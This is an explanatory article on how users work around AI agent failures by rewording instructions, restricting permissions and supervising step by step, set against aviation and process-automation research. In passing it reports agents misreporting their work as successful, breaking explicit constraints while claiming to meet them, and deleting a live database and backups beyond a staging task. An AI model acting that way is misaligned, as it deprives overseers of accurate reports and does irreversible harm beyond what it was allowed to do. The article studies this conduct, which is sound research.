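# User workarounds for AI agent failures and what they reveal about gaps in agent design

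## The three workarounds and what a specification gap is

A user workaround for an AI agent failure is a change a person makes in how they work to get past a problem in the agent that they cannot or do not fix. The three main workarounds are rewording instructions, restricting what the agent may do, and supervising it step by step. Researchers in human-computer interaction and software engineering have begun to study these workarounds, partly to understand how they burden users and partly because they may show where agent design falls short.

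An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Simon Willison (2025) settled on nearly the same definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write software. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the proposal and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn is over. Some products show a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs, for every step. Others let low-risk edits through and ask about the rest, and some run the agent without any confirmation.

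### Why a request leaves so much unsaid

Someone who types "fix this piece of code" delegates both the task and the choice of how to do it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard this as unavoidable because people delegate in short, high-level sentences. The agent must interpret the request, choose its actions and decide what to report back, and any of these decisions can lead it to complete the task in a way the user did not want.

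Economists' theory of incomplete contracts, which goes back to 1986 work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, addresses a version of this problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, borrows that theory. No contract can cover every contingency, so much depends on who has the right to decide what it leaves out. While an agent is running, it has that right by default. All three workarounds can be understood as users' attempts to take some of it back.

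People also leave out things they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study in which hired annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and got all of it across only 34% of the time. Sometimes users do not yet know what to ask for. *Programming by Chat* (2026) found that in 11,579 sessions with AI assistants built into code editors, requirements emerged over several turns, and corrections often introduced constraints that the developer had not stated before. Few one-line requests come close to the definition of good delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which includes clarity of intent and clear specifications of roles and boundaries.

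### One failing test

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing automated test, which is a small program that checks whether other code gives the right result. The agent repairs the fault and the test passes, but the agent also rewrites two other files that worked before, and the developer now has to read them.

The next time, she adds "change only this file" to her request. Some days later, she makes the other files read-only so that attempts to edit them fail. Eventually, she turns on permission prompts for every edit and reads each proposed change before approving it.

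Each workaround acts on a different part of the loop. The added sentence changes what the model reads, and it helps only if the model complies. The read-only setting limits what the computer will carry out, whatever the model proposes. However, an agent with broad access to the machine may be able to switch the setting back, and the setting gets in the way when a correct fix needs a second file. Approving every edit lets the developer review each proposed change before it is made. She can catch problems she never thought to forbid, but every approval takes her attention.

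Users combine these workarounds. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who asks the agent for a plan and no code, then reviews the plan before the agent "does a ton of work". The developer rewords the instruction solely to create a chance to supervise. Mittal and colleagues started from Reddit posts about delegation failures and asked experienced users what they would do differently in the longer term. The researchers sorted the answers into changes of instruction, changes of permission, manual verification and other answers. Their "verification" is somewhat broader than step-by-step supervision, since it also covers reading the changes after the agent has finished.

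### What counts as a workaround

The word "workaround" has a history in research on office and hospital software. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines a workaround as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working, made to overcome, bypass or soften something that people think is keeping them from efficiency, effectiveness or another goal. The obstacle may be a missing feature, a mishap, an established practice or a manager's rule. Alter intended the definition to be broader than most earlier ones, but it excludes mistakes, because nobody intends them, and formal projects that redesign the whole system.

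This definition is neutral about whether workarounds are good or bad. In one of Alter's examples, the obstacle was a safeguard. The ordering system in some nursing homes blocked excessive doses of medication, so staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug to reach the full amount instead of consulting the pharmacist or physician about the dose.

Other researchers have defined the term differently. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, reviewed 84 papers, sorted their definitions into five groups and found that the word did not always refer to the same phenomena. Some papers counted any deviation from set procedure, which would include plain errors. One study counted every action that follows from resistance to a system, including a worker deliberately bringing in computer viruses from home. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk proposed a narrower definition based on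 the behaviour that most of the papers described. In their definition, a workaround offers "an alternative path to the same goal" when the designed path is blocked, and leaves the block at least partly in place. *A chronology of definitions*, which follows the term from 1986 to 2023, ends with the search for a definitive version still under way.

The choice of definition matters for agents because their intended use is often unclear. An agent's makers expect people to type requests and improve them, so on the narrow definition, "change only this file" may count only as a better second attempt at using the agent as intended. Locking files with the operating system's settings, because the agent's menus have no such option, fits that definition much more easily. On Alter's definition, all three of the developer's moves qualify, since she met an obstacle and changed how she works. This broader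 definition is more useful for collecting evidence, but it doesn't distinguish patches for a defective product from ordinary good practice, and much of the argument about workarounds depends on that distinction.

### Five kinds of specification gap

Machine learning researchers already use "specification" for a problem that arises in training. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates what a designer wants a system to do, the proxy objective that the designer gives it to learn from, and what the system ends up doing. The user of a finished agent faces a similar layering later on. A specification gap, as the term applies here, is a difference between how the user expects the agent to behave and what the request, the agent's training or the product actually settles or enforces. It comes in five kinds, all of which could turn up in the case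 of the failing test:

1. The request left something open. The developer never mentioned the other files.
2. The agent ignored what she said. She wrote "change only this file" and it edited the others anyway.
3. A default overrode a stated preference. She asked for the smallest possible fix, and the agent added extra safety checks because that is usually good practice.
4. No control exists to enforce the limit. She wants to close off the other files for this one task, and the product has no setting for it.
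5. The user cannot see what happened. The agent's closing message reports a passing test and omits the two rewritten files.

The best evidence on how often some of these occur comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They searched 20,574 real coding sessions for pushback, messages in which a developer corrects, rejects or objects to what the agent did, and extracted 16,118 episodes. They attributed 36.49% of the episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction, 15.36% to an underspecified request and 2.44% to a default that overrode an explicit constraint. An underspecified request may leave out only a small detail, as when a developer who wants numbered pages asks for pagination and gets a page that scrolls forever.

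These shares are rough. A language model assigned the causes and matched the experts' labels 72% of the time. The category for ignored instructions includes whatever the more specific causes do not explain, and 26.85% of episodes had no cause identifiable from the log. The method also misses developers who fixed the code themselves without saying anything, so it leaves out a good many workarounds. Still, the gap between the two largest shares is wide enough to be evidence against the idea that users cause most of these failures with vague requests.

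*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words, together with everything else available to the agent, do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. "Fix the failing test" may therefore be complete in a project whose standing rules forbid edits elsewhere, but incomplete in a project without those rules.

Tang and colleagues did not code missing controls as a cause, and a chat log is a poor place to look for them because it records what the developer typed, not the setting she failed to find. Incidents provide better evidence. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case at PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it deleted the live database and its backups. They attribute this to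 a scope that the instruction did not enforce. But an instruction can't enforce a scope by itself, and access credentials that worked only in staging would have blocked the deletion however the instruction was worded. The incident therefore belongs under missing controls at least as much as under open requests.

Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of episodes, for instance by saying a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed otherwise. (This figure describes a form of failure and the earlier ones describe causes, so they cannot be added together.) In more than a quarter of the misreported episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit constraint, sometimes while reporting that it had met it. Misreporting hides outcomes from users, which can lead to what aviation researchers call automation surprise, in which an automated system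 does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain.

An open request can also lead to a hidden outcome. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write research reports, sorts their responses to vague queries into three types: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. In the last case, the user gets a full answer with no hint that the agent chose one of several interpretations.

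### Specification gaps and capability gaps

All five differ from a capability gap, which exists when the agent cannot do the task even with a complete request and working limits. In the invented case, an agent with a capability gap would edit only the permitted file and still leave the test failing. Tang and colleagues recorded faulty code in 17.82% of their episodes, and capability gaps presumably explain much of it. Mittal and colleagues excluded "pure capability limitations" from their study of delegation.

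An experiment can separate the two by holding the task fixed and varying only what the agent knows about it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 tasks in *AM-Bench*. They wrote one complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, for 20,160 runs. They scored completion, whether the agent produced the required result, separately from compliance, whether it stayed within the rules of the complete version. When the constraints were unclear or absent, completion fell by 2.1 percentage points and compliance fell by 73.0. The agents could still do the work, but they did it in ways the complete request would have ruled out.

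Part of that drop follows from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen, and the test environments contained restricted tools that made violations more likely. The 73 points are therefore not an estimate for ordinary use. But the experiment reproduces the user's situation fairly well, because users also judge results by rules they never stated. It also shows how a specification gap can look like incompetence. When goals were unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and the experimenters never replied.

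Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in software operations tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They kept each environment and its one correct action fixed and varied how clearly the instruction specified the action, the target and how far the consequences would reach. Across five set-ups, the agent hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Most of the 2,208 prompts were deliberately vague and the agents acted without human approval, so these figures again apply to agents under pressure to guess.

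Ignored instructions are the hardest failures to classify as either specification gaps or capability limits. Leaving a file alone takes no programming skill, but remembering that instruction for over a hundred steps might reasonably count as a capability, and Tang and colleagues list lost context as a separate cause, in 4.30% of episodes. It is still practical to treat ignored instructions as specification gaps, because locking the files makes the agent do what the developer said, whereas a lock can't help an agent fix a test that is beyond its ability.

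### Four readings, and why the evidence is mostly about code

People disagree about what these workarounds reveal, and there are four main interpretations. The first is that they show which controls and feedback the product lacks. The developer locks files by hand, for example, because no button does it for her. The second is that they are hidden supervision work, which estimates of what agents save can easily leave out. The third, more worrying interpretation is that they create a false sense of safety, because a written rule or a long run of approvals can reassure the user without stopping the agent. The fourth is that they are ordinary skilled work, because anyone who delegates competently states limits, grants access carefully and checks the result. All four could be true of the same developer, but they call for different remedies, from new settings to better user training.

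Most of the evidence for choosing among them concerns coding agents, because agents caught on first in coding and because coding leaves records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions and found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Some developers publish their session logs alongside their code, and Anthropic drew on about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent for a single analysis. When Mittal and colleagues looked for online communities devoted to agents for research, writing or administration, they found groups of fewer than a hundred members, mostly inactive.

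Use of agents is spreading faster than research on them. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex, originally a tool for software developers, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. These new users may find it harder to undo an agent's mistakes than the programmers in the studies did. A developer can usually list every line that an agent changed and restore the old version, but someone whose agent has emailed the wrong client can't undo that.

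## The view that workarounds show which controls and feedback are missing

On the first of the four readings, the developer's locking of her files by hand is evidence about the product. It gave her no direct way to do what she wanted, so she spent time and attention making her own. People rarely go to that trouble when they can see an easier control. If many users independently build the same workaround, the designer most likely left something out. The type of workaround also suggests what is missing. A user who restricts the agent by hand probably lacks a control, and a user who watches every step probably lacks a display that would tell her when to look.

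### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The theory behind this view is older than language models. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, started from a mismatch between people's goals, which they express in their own terms, and a machine's physical mechanisms and states. In one of his examples, he wanted to set separate temperatures for the freezer and fresh food compartments of his refrigerator, which had a control labeled for each. But each control affected both compartments, and the temperatures took 24 hours to settle after a change. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling unit and one thermostat, which the labels concealed.

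Norman called the distance between a person's goal and the machine's mechanisms the gulf of execution. The person crosses it by forming an intention, planning a sequence of actions and carrying them out. The gulf of evaluation runs from the machine's state back to the goal, and the person crosses it by perceiving the state, interpreting it and judging whether it is what she wanted. Setting the goal and these six steps make up seven stages, which Norman offered as an approximation because people skip and repeat them.

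Designers can bridge a gulf by making controls and displays match what users care about, and users can bridge it by working out plans and interpretations that suit the machine. Norman thought the main responsibility lay with the designer. In his terms, a workaround is a bridge that the user had to build. Telling the agent to "change only this file" and using the read-only setting both bridge the gulf of execution, while reading each proposed edit bridges the gulf of evaluation.

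The gulf of execution can remain even when users can tell an agent their goals in their own words. Norman valued visible controls partly because they remind people of what is possible, and an empty text box doesn't list the limits a user could set. He also warned that every aid has a drawback. Menus help people choose an action but can slow them down when they carry it out, and extra information about results can distract them from deciding what to do next. A designer may therefore have had a reason to leave a control out.

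### Norman's argument about feedback

Three years later, Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, that poor feedback caused the problems commonly blamed on too much automation in industry. Automatic equipment worked well in normal conditions but gave people too little information to take over when conditions changed.

In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another incident, a fuel leak unbalanced an aircraft, and the autopilot again compensated without alerting the crew. That crew caught the problem because the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, which led the captain to look around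 and notice that the control wheel had turned to the right.

Norman then imagined a captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying would be just as automatic, but a first officer who had to keep correcting would probably mention it. Norman also described a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer didn't realise because this captain rarely answered him anyway. If silence can cause the same trouble with a human at the controls, automation can't be the whole explanation.

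The fuel leak also shows that feedback requires more than available data, since the wheel had been turning in front of the crew all along. When Norman joined an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report. Norman didn't think adding alarms would solve this, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. He wanted feedback closer to the informal chatter of a good crew, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it.

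He said designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. A device that performs its function looks finished. Similarly, a coding agent can make a test pass without telling anyone which files it changed.

In 1989, no machine understood enough to make a useful remark. Language models make such remarks easily, but Tang and colleagues found that the remarks are sometimes false. Being told that a failing task is going well is worse than being told nothing, so good feedback from agents has to include records that the model does not write, such as a list of changed files taken directly from the disk.

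### Automation surprise and mode error

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to examine what happens when pilots lose track of what automatic flight systems are doing. Citing Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, they count it as an automation surprise when the system does something unexpected or fails to do something the crew expected.

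Many of these surprises involve modes, the configurations that determine how a system responds to input. A mode error occurs when a pilot does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Woods and Sarter insist that the error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

The surprise can begin when a pilot makes an entry in the wrong mode, or when the system changes mode by itself because of its internal logic and sensor readings. The crew then have a false picture of what the aircraft will do. The cockpit displays the current mode, but in small indications that are easy to overlook. The crew usually discover the mismatch only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they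 may not have time to recover. According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak.

Pilots described these incidents by asking what the system was doing, why it had done something, what it would do next, how they had got into this mode and how they could stop it. One complaint was "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

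Pilots also developed workarounds like those of agent users. Some followed fixed recipes for getting the system to do what they wanted, as agent users do when they reuse wordings that have worked before. Many restricted which parts of the automation they used, either in general or in difficult situations. Staring at the display resembled step-by-step supervision of an agent. Woods and Sarter argue that this expertise explains why clumsy automation led to so few accidents. If they are right, a good safety record can hide a design fault because users compensate for it, which is a strong reason to study workarounds as well as accidents.

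### How often pilots are surprised

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, surveyed airline pilots in the Netherlands to measure how common automation surprises are in ordinary flying. They analysed 200 questionnaires from pilots they had recruited through the Dutch pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The questionnaire asked each pilot to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event. One pilot said that reprogramming an approach while flying it can make the plane turn back towards the start of the approach if it is in a particular navigation mode.

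In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts had used the same survey to estimate that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year. In 90% of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event led to damage.

Of the pilots who said how they discovered the surprise, 89% had noticed it themselves, 7% had learned of it from an alerting system and 5% from the other pilot. This fits the claim that cockpit displays rarely reveal a misunderstanding, but doesn't prove it. The answer options did not distinguish between noticing a display and noticing the plane behaving unexpectedly, and pilots could not report surprises that went undetected.

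The pilots' explanations are harder to interpret. Pilots could name several causes for each event, and they included "system malfunction" in 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker doubted that so many certified aircraft systems had broken, and took most of these answers to mean that the pilot had misunderstood a system that was working as designed. That is plausible, but it is an inference that contradicts what the pilots said. De Boer and Dekker also concluded that too much trust was a minor cause, at 12%, but that figure is 38 mentions out of all 315 reasons the pilots gave. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21%, so excessive trust was probably about as common as lack of knowledge, which they put at 19%.

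*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, provides better evidence that the design matters. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases in which the automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases. The same pilots explained every case, so differences in their general ability can't account for the range. Either some behaviour was much harder to understand, or pilots had encountered it less often.

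### The pilots' questions in an agent session

Each of the pilots' questions has a counterpart in the case of the failing test. The last column of the table lists possible remedies, which overlap with developers' requests for agents that are bounded, observable and reversible.

| Pilot's question | What prompts it | The developer's workaround | What a designer could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | The agent has been busy for ten minutes | She reads the log as it scrolls past | A short, live list of changed files |
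| Why did it do this? | Two working files look different | She asks the agent to explain | A link from each change to the error or instruction that led to it |
| What will it do next? | She fears it will touch more files | She asks for a plan before any code | A plan that she can edit and that limits later actions |
| How did I get into this mode? | The agent has stopped asking permission | She searches the settings or starts again | A constant display of what it may do without asking |
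| How do I stop it from doing this? | It keeps editing other files | She makes them read-only | A limit that lasts for one task |

The comparison with autopilots is inexact in several ways. A pilot instructs an autopilot by selecting modes and entering target values, such as an altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation advises that pilots should always be able to answer the question "What did I tell the aircraft to do?" The developer who told an agent to "fix the failing test" may be unable to answer the equivalent question, because her instruction didn't specify whether the agent could edit other files. Her problem can therefore begin with the instruction itself, before any mode has changed.

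Flight modes are also finite, and engineers have documented how each one behaves. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and its maker can replace it with a new version next month. A pilot can therefore learn how the machine behaves in a way that an agent user can't, and better displays won't remove all the uncertainty.

The developer has more time to respond than a flight crew does, because she can stop the agent and come back to it later, while a crew can't pause an aircraft in mid-air. Discovering a problem late also does her less harm than it does a pilot, as long as she can undo what the agent did.

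Finally, airlines train their pilots, although training managers told Woods and Sarter that the training time was too short. Most people receive no training before they use an agent.

### Novices using two general-purpose agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who had never used an agent as they tried Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two general-purpose products that could operate a computer. Each participant thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, prepare slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

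The researchers had chosen tasks that the agents could do, and participants mostly succeeded. They also liked the products. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 69.2 to 90.6 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. Shome and colleagues nevertheless found five barriers:

- The agents' abilities didn't match what users expected, so users hesitated over what to ask and felt that the first prompt had to be perfect.
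- The agents presumed trust they had not earned, for example by planning a trip without asking about preferences.
- They imposed one style of collaboration on people who wanted different amounts of involvement.
- They demanded too much communication, both in writing instructions and in reading long logs.
- They failed to recognise their own limits and sometimes repeated an action that could not work.

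Several participants asked for controls outright. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Another wanted a stop button. Some wanted to edit the slides directly because they found it hard to describe precisely what they meant by "better images". These requests are direct evidence of missing controls, although people who ask for a button in a one-hour session may not use it later.

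A workaround can show that something is missing but mislead observers about whether it is a control or feedback. Fourteen participants met at least one operational error, and Operator generally gave no error message when it froze. Many users didn't realise that it had failed. They blamed a website, their own computer or themselves, and kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in, though no wording could have helped. Someone who saw only those prompts might conclude that users needed a better way to give instructions, when they needed a message saying that the agent had stopped.

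Shome and colleagues propose that agents should learn the user's preferences, recognise their own limits, adapt the interface to the task and the person, let users shape the plan as well as the execution, accept input other than free text, and support precise revisions. They suggest that the agent list its steps, its tools and what it will need from the user, and start work only after the user approves. Users could give input by filling in templates, choosing from lists of options or demonstrating a task. They could make revisions using controls that pause the agent, change its speed or skip a step.

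The researchers did not test these proposals, and some could conflict. For example, an agent that asks enough questions to learn someone's preferences adds to the communication that users already found tiring. The participants were mostly frequent users of generative AI in the United States. OpenAI has since folded Operator into another product, so the particular faults may be gone, but the proposals address a more general problem, since any agent that works alone for a while has to let its user check its progress and steer it.

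### Digital desire paths

Planners call the track that pedestrians wear across a lawn a desire path, and some wait for these tracks to appear before paving them. Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann (2024) apply the idea to software in *Digital Desire Paths*, proposing that designers watch how people work around a system, find the goal behind the behaviour and revise the system to serve it. Makers of coding agents have done something similar by turning users' habit of asking for a plan first into a product feature.

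Wiesche and colleagues based the idea on observations and 28 interviews at a hospital and a car manufacturer. The hospital required doctors to keep patient records inside its system, but doctors who wanted to finish their paperwork at home copied records to USB sticks. The IT department disabled the USB ports, so the doctors began emailing the records to themselves. Blocking email would have disrupted too much other work. Meanwhile, doctors had started marking sensitive records in a spare field in the system, which they called the "VIP flag", and they agreed among themselves not to take those records home. The IT department let this continue, and the researchers saw no further workarounds.

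The carmaker was stricter. Its engineers moved between workstations all day and left them logged in to avoid typing passwords. The IT department then required a company ID card in each machine. Engineers reported their cards lost, got replacements and left the old cards in place, which kept working for some time. When IT staff began inspecting desks and confiscating cards, some engineers broke the cards so that nothing stuck out of the slot.

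Suppression failed at the carmaker because the engineers still had to switch machines many times a day. This supports the claim that designers should look for the need behind a workaround. However, two organisations are too few to show that accommodation generally works better, and the hospital was looser than the carmaker in other ways. Whether the hospital succeeded also depends on who is judging. The doctors and the IT department accepted the compromise, but doctors were still taking patients' records home against the privacy policy, and the patients had no part in the agreement.

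### Features that users miss and rules that have a purpose

Wiesche and colleagues separate workarounds caused by a badly designed system from those caused by a conflict between two of an organisation's rules or goals, and they deliberately studied the second kind. Unrestricted export of records and permanent login would have satisfied users most directly, but the organisations had good reason to refuse both. The USB sticks and the broken cards were therefore not simply signs of a missing feature.

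The same can happen with agents. Suppose a company gives its agent read-only access to a customer database, and employees keep pasting an administrator's password into the chat so that the agent can make corrections. The repeated workaround shows that they need a quicker way to correct records, but not that the agent should have permission to change every record. The designer has to ask whom the restriction protects, since it may protect people whose behaviour doesn't appear in the logs.

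The view also runs into difficulty when the feature already exists. Manus let users send new instructions while it was working and displayed a message inviting them to do so. Some participants in the study by Shome and colleagues missed the message. Others saw it but hesitated because they feared that a new prompt would derail the agent or lose its progress. Their wish for more control is therefore at best partial evidence that a control was missing.

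Norman's theory accounts for this. Users form their idea of a machine from what it shows them, so a control doesn't close the gulf if they can't find it or predict its effect. This is a fair defence of the view, but it changes the remedy. Manus users needed clear assurance that interrupting the agent was safe more than they needed another way to interrupt it.

The distinction matters because adding features has drawbacks. Pilots told Woods and Sarter that they knew there was some way to get the automation to do what they wanted, and some training departments didn't use certain modes. Designers had presumably added each mode to meet somebody's need, but together the modes made the system harder to follow. A product team that built a new setting for every popular agent workaround could create the same problem. Before building one, the team could show the existing feature to people who use the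 workaround and see whether they switch. If they do, they hadn't known about the control. If they try it and go back to locking files by hand, the case for a missing control is much stronger.

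## The view that workarounds are hidden supervision work

Locking files by hand takes the developer time, whether or not the product should have done it for her. On the second reading, that time is the most important thing about the workaround. If her precautions work, the test passes, only one file changes and nothing else breaks. The finished task then looks like a success for the agent, with almost no trace of the sentence she added, the settings she changed or the edits she read.

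The usual measures of agents also leave out this labour. Benchmarks typically run an agent unsupervised, so their scores can't include the effort of supervising it, and a subscription price covers computing but not the customer's attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers mostly measure an agent's success by outcomes such as speed and accuracy, while telling users in their products to double-check the results. Users who check well also hide the agent's faults, as skilled pilots did with badly designed cockpit systems.

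Sociologists call the coordinating and gap-filling that lets other work go ahead "articulation work". Alter notes that formal descriptions of a process leave it out, that management systems tend to miss it, and that people often devise workarounds while doing it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists who treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without that variation. On that argument, the developer's improvised checks help make the agent usable, and customers supply part of the reliability that its maker sells.

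### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can leave people with harder work. It mainly covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge describes designers who consider the operator unreliable and try to automate the job away, but still leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. What remains may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting.

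One of these tasks is to monitor the automatic system. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

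Bainbridge also argued that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can. The operator can't follow the calculations in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator could use it to tell which ones to accept.

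The operator's other task is to take over when the automation fails. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, but this skill fades without use, as does knowledge of how the plant behaves. Someone who has only monitored for years may overshoot like a beginner. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who monitors automation may have to act at once. Take-overs happen when something is already wrong, so they require more than the usual skill even though the operator's skill has faded. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the job by hand.

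Not all of this carries over to coding agents. The half-hour limit concerns displays where almost nothing happens, but a coding agent produces plenty to look at. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of practice, so the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most operator training. By that logic, users get less practice as agents become more reliable. The impossible task also applies only in part. The developer knows what she wanted, which the agent may not, so she adds something by judging whether a result is acceptable. She is closer to the plant operator's position when the agent writes code faster than she can read it, or in a language she barely knows.

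The closest parallel in Bainbridge's paper is a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. A developer who works out the fix in her head before reading the agent's version does much the same. But Bainbridge cited a later experiment by Ephrath and Young with mixed results. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that automation helps most when people are busy.

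### Clumsy automation

Cockpit automation often had the opposite effect. Woods, Dekker and colleagues credit Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews, with the term "clumsy automation" for technology that brings new burdens as well as the expected benefits. The burdens tend to come when people are busiest. In cruise, when the crew has little to do, a flight management computer saves them work they could easily have managed. If air traffic control then changes the runway during the approach, they may have to look down and reprogram the computer while also flying the aircraft. Woods and Sarter explain the timing by what they call the escalation principle: the more trouble there is, the more information people have to gather and exchange, so any extra work the interface requires comes when they have the least time for it.

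*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on their workload. In a later presentation, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener said that these cockpits required less physical work, which an observer can see, but a great deal of planning and monitoring. This kind of change makes supervision easy to overlook.

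*Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation* describes similar problems among hospital staff when new computerized technology was introduced in a group of heart surgery operating rooms. The staff altered both the system and their own tasks to keep the work going, and the researchers proposed studying such changes to expose previously hidden work.

An agent could be clumsy in the same sense. It saves the developer little work when the fix is a single line. When a release is due in an hour and the agent has changed twelve files, she has to reconstruct what it did before she can repair anything. She can also decide not to use the agent. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." A developer who follows that advice leaves no agent session to study, so logs will tend to omit the cases where supervising the agent looked like too much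 work.

### Work-arounds, make-work and kludges

Koopman and Hoffman (2003), in *Work-arounds, make-work, and kludges*, complained that researchers on intelligent systems had not clearly defined these terms and treated what they describe as embarrassing. Koopman and Hoffman wanted to study all three as an integral part of how people and computers work together. They used "work-around" roughly as Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk later did, to mean another route to a goal when the first is blocked. Make-work, in the ordinary sense, is activity that keeps people busy without advancing the goal, and a kludge is an inelegant fix made from parts that don't fit together well. A single action can fit more than one of these definitions.

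Telling an agent to "change only this file" is a workaround if the agent complies. Repeating the instruction because the agent ignored it is closer to make-work, since the repetition adds no new information. Over several months, such instructions may pile up in a rules file, which the agent reads at the start of each session, and a file full of warnings about failures that nobody remembers is a kludge.

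Locking the other files is both a workaround and a kludge. It achieves her goal, but the read-only setting blocks her edits as well as the agent's, so she has to unlock the files before she can work on them.

Step-by-step supervision is harder to classify. Approving an action that could not have done any harm is make-work, and a long run of such approvals can wear down the attention the user needs for a dangerous action. A check that finds nothing wrong isn't necessarily make-work, because the user couldn't have known the result beforehand, but it is useful only if the result could have changed what she did next. The complaint about hidden labour is strongest for approvals she would have given whatever the screen showed, because she puts in the effort and gets nothing back.

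### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Supervising agents takes time, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their position paper of August 2026 that it also wears down the abilities it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues had already argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The 2026 position paper therefore supports keeping the overseer and calls for conditions in which a person can do the job.

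Part of their case is that companies design agents in ways that make them hard to supervise from the first day of use. The user has to pursue her own goal while authorising the agent's actions, judging whether they are safe and anticipating their consequences. Plans, tool calls and reasoning text appear faster than she can review them and are scattered across the interface. The agent also usually presents its proposal before she has formed her own view, which makes her more likely to agree.

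The other part concerns prolonged use. People who delegate get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning results, and people who use an agent while learning a task may never acquire the skill to judge its work. When the agent rarely needs help, users also lose track of what is going on and are poorly prepared when it does. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to agent users.

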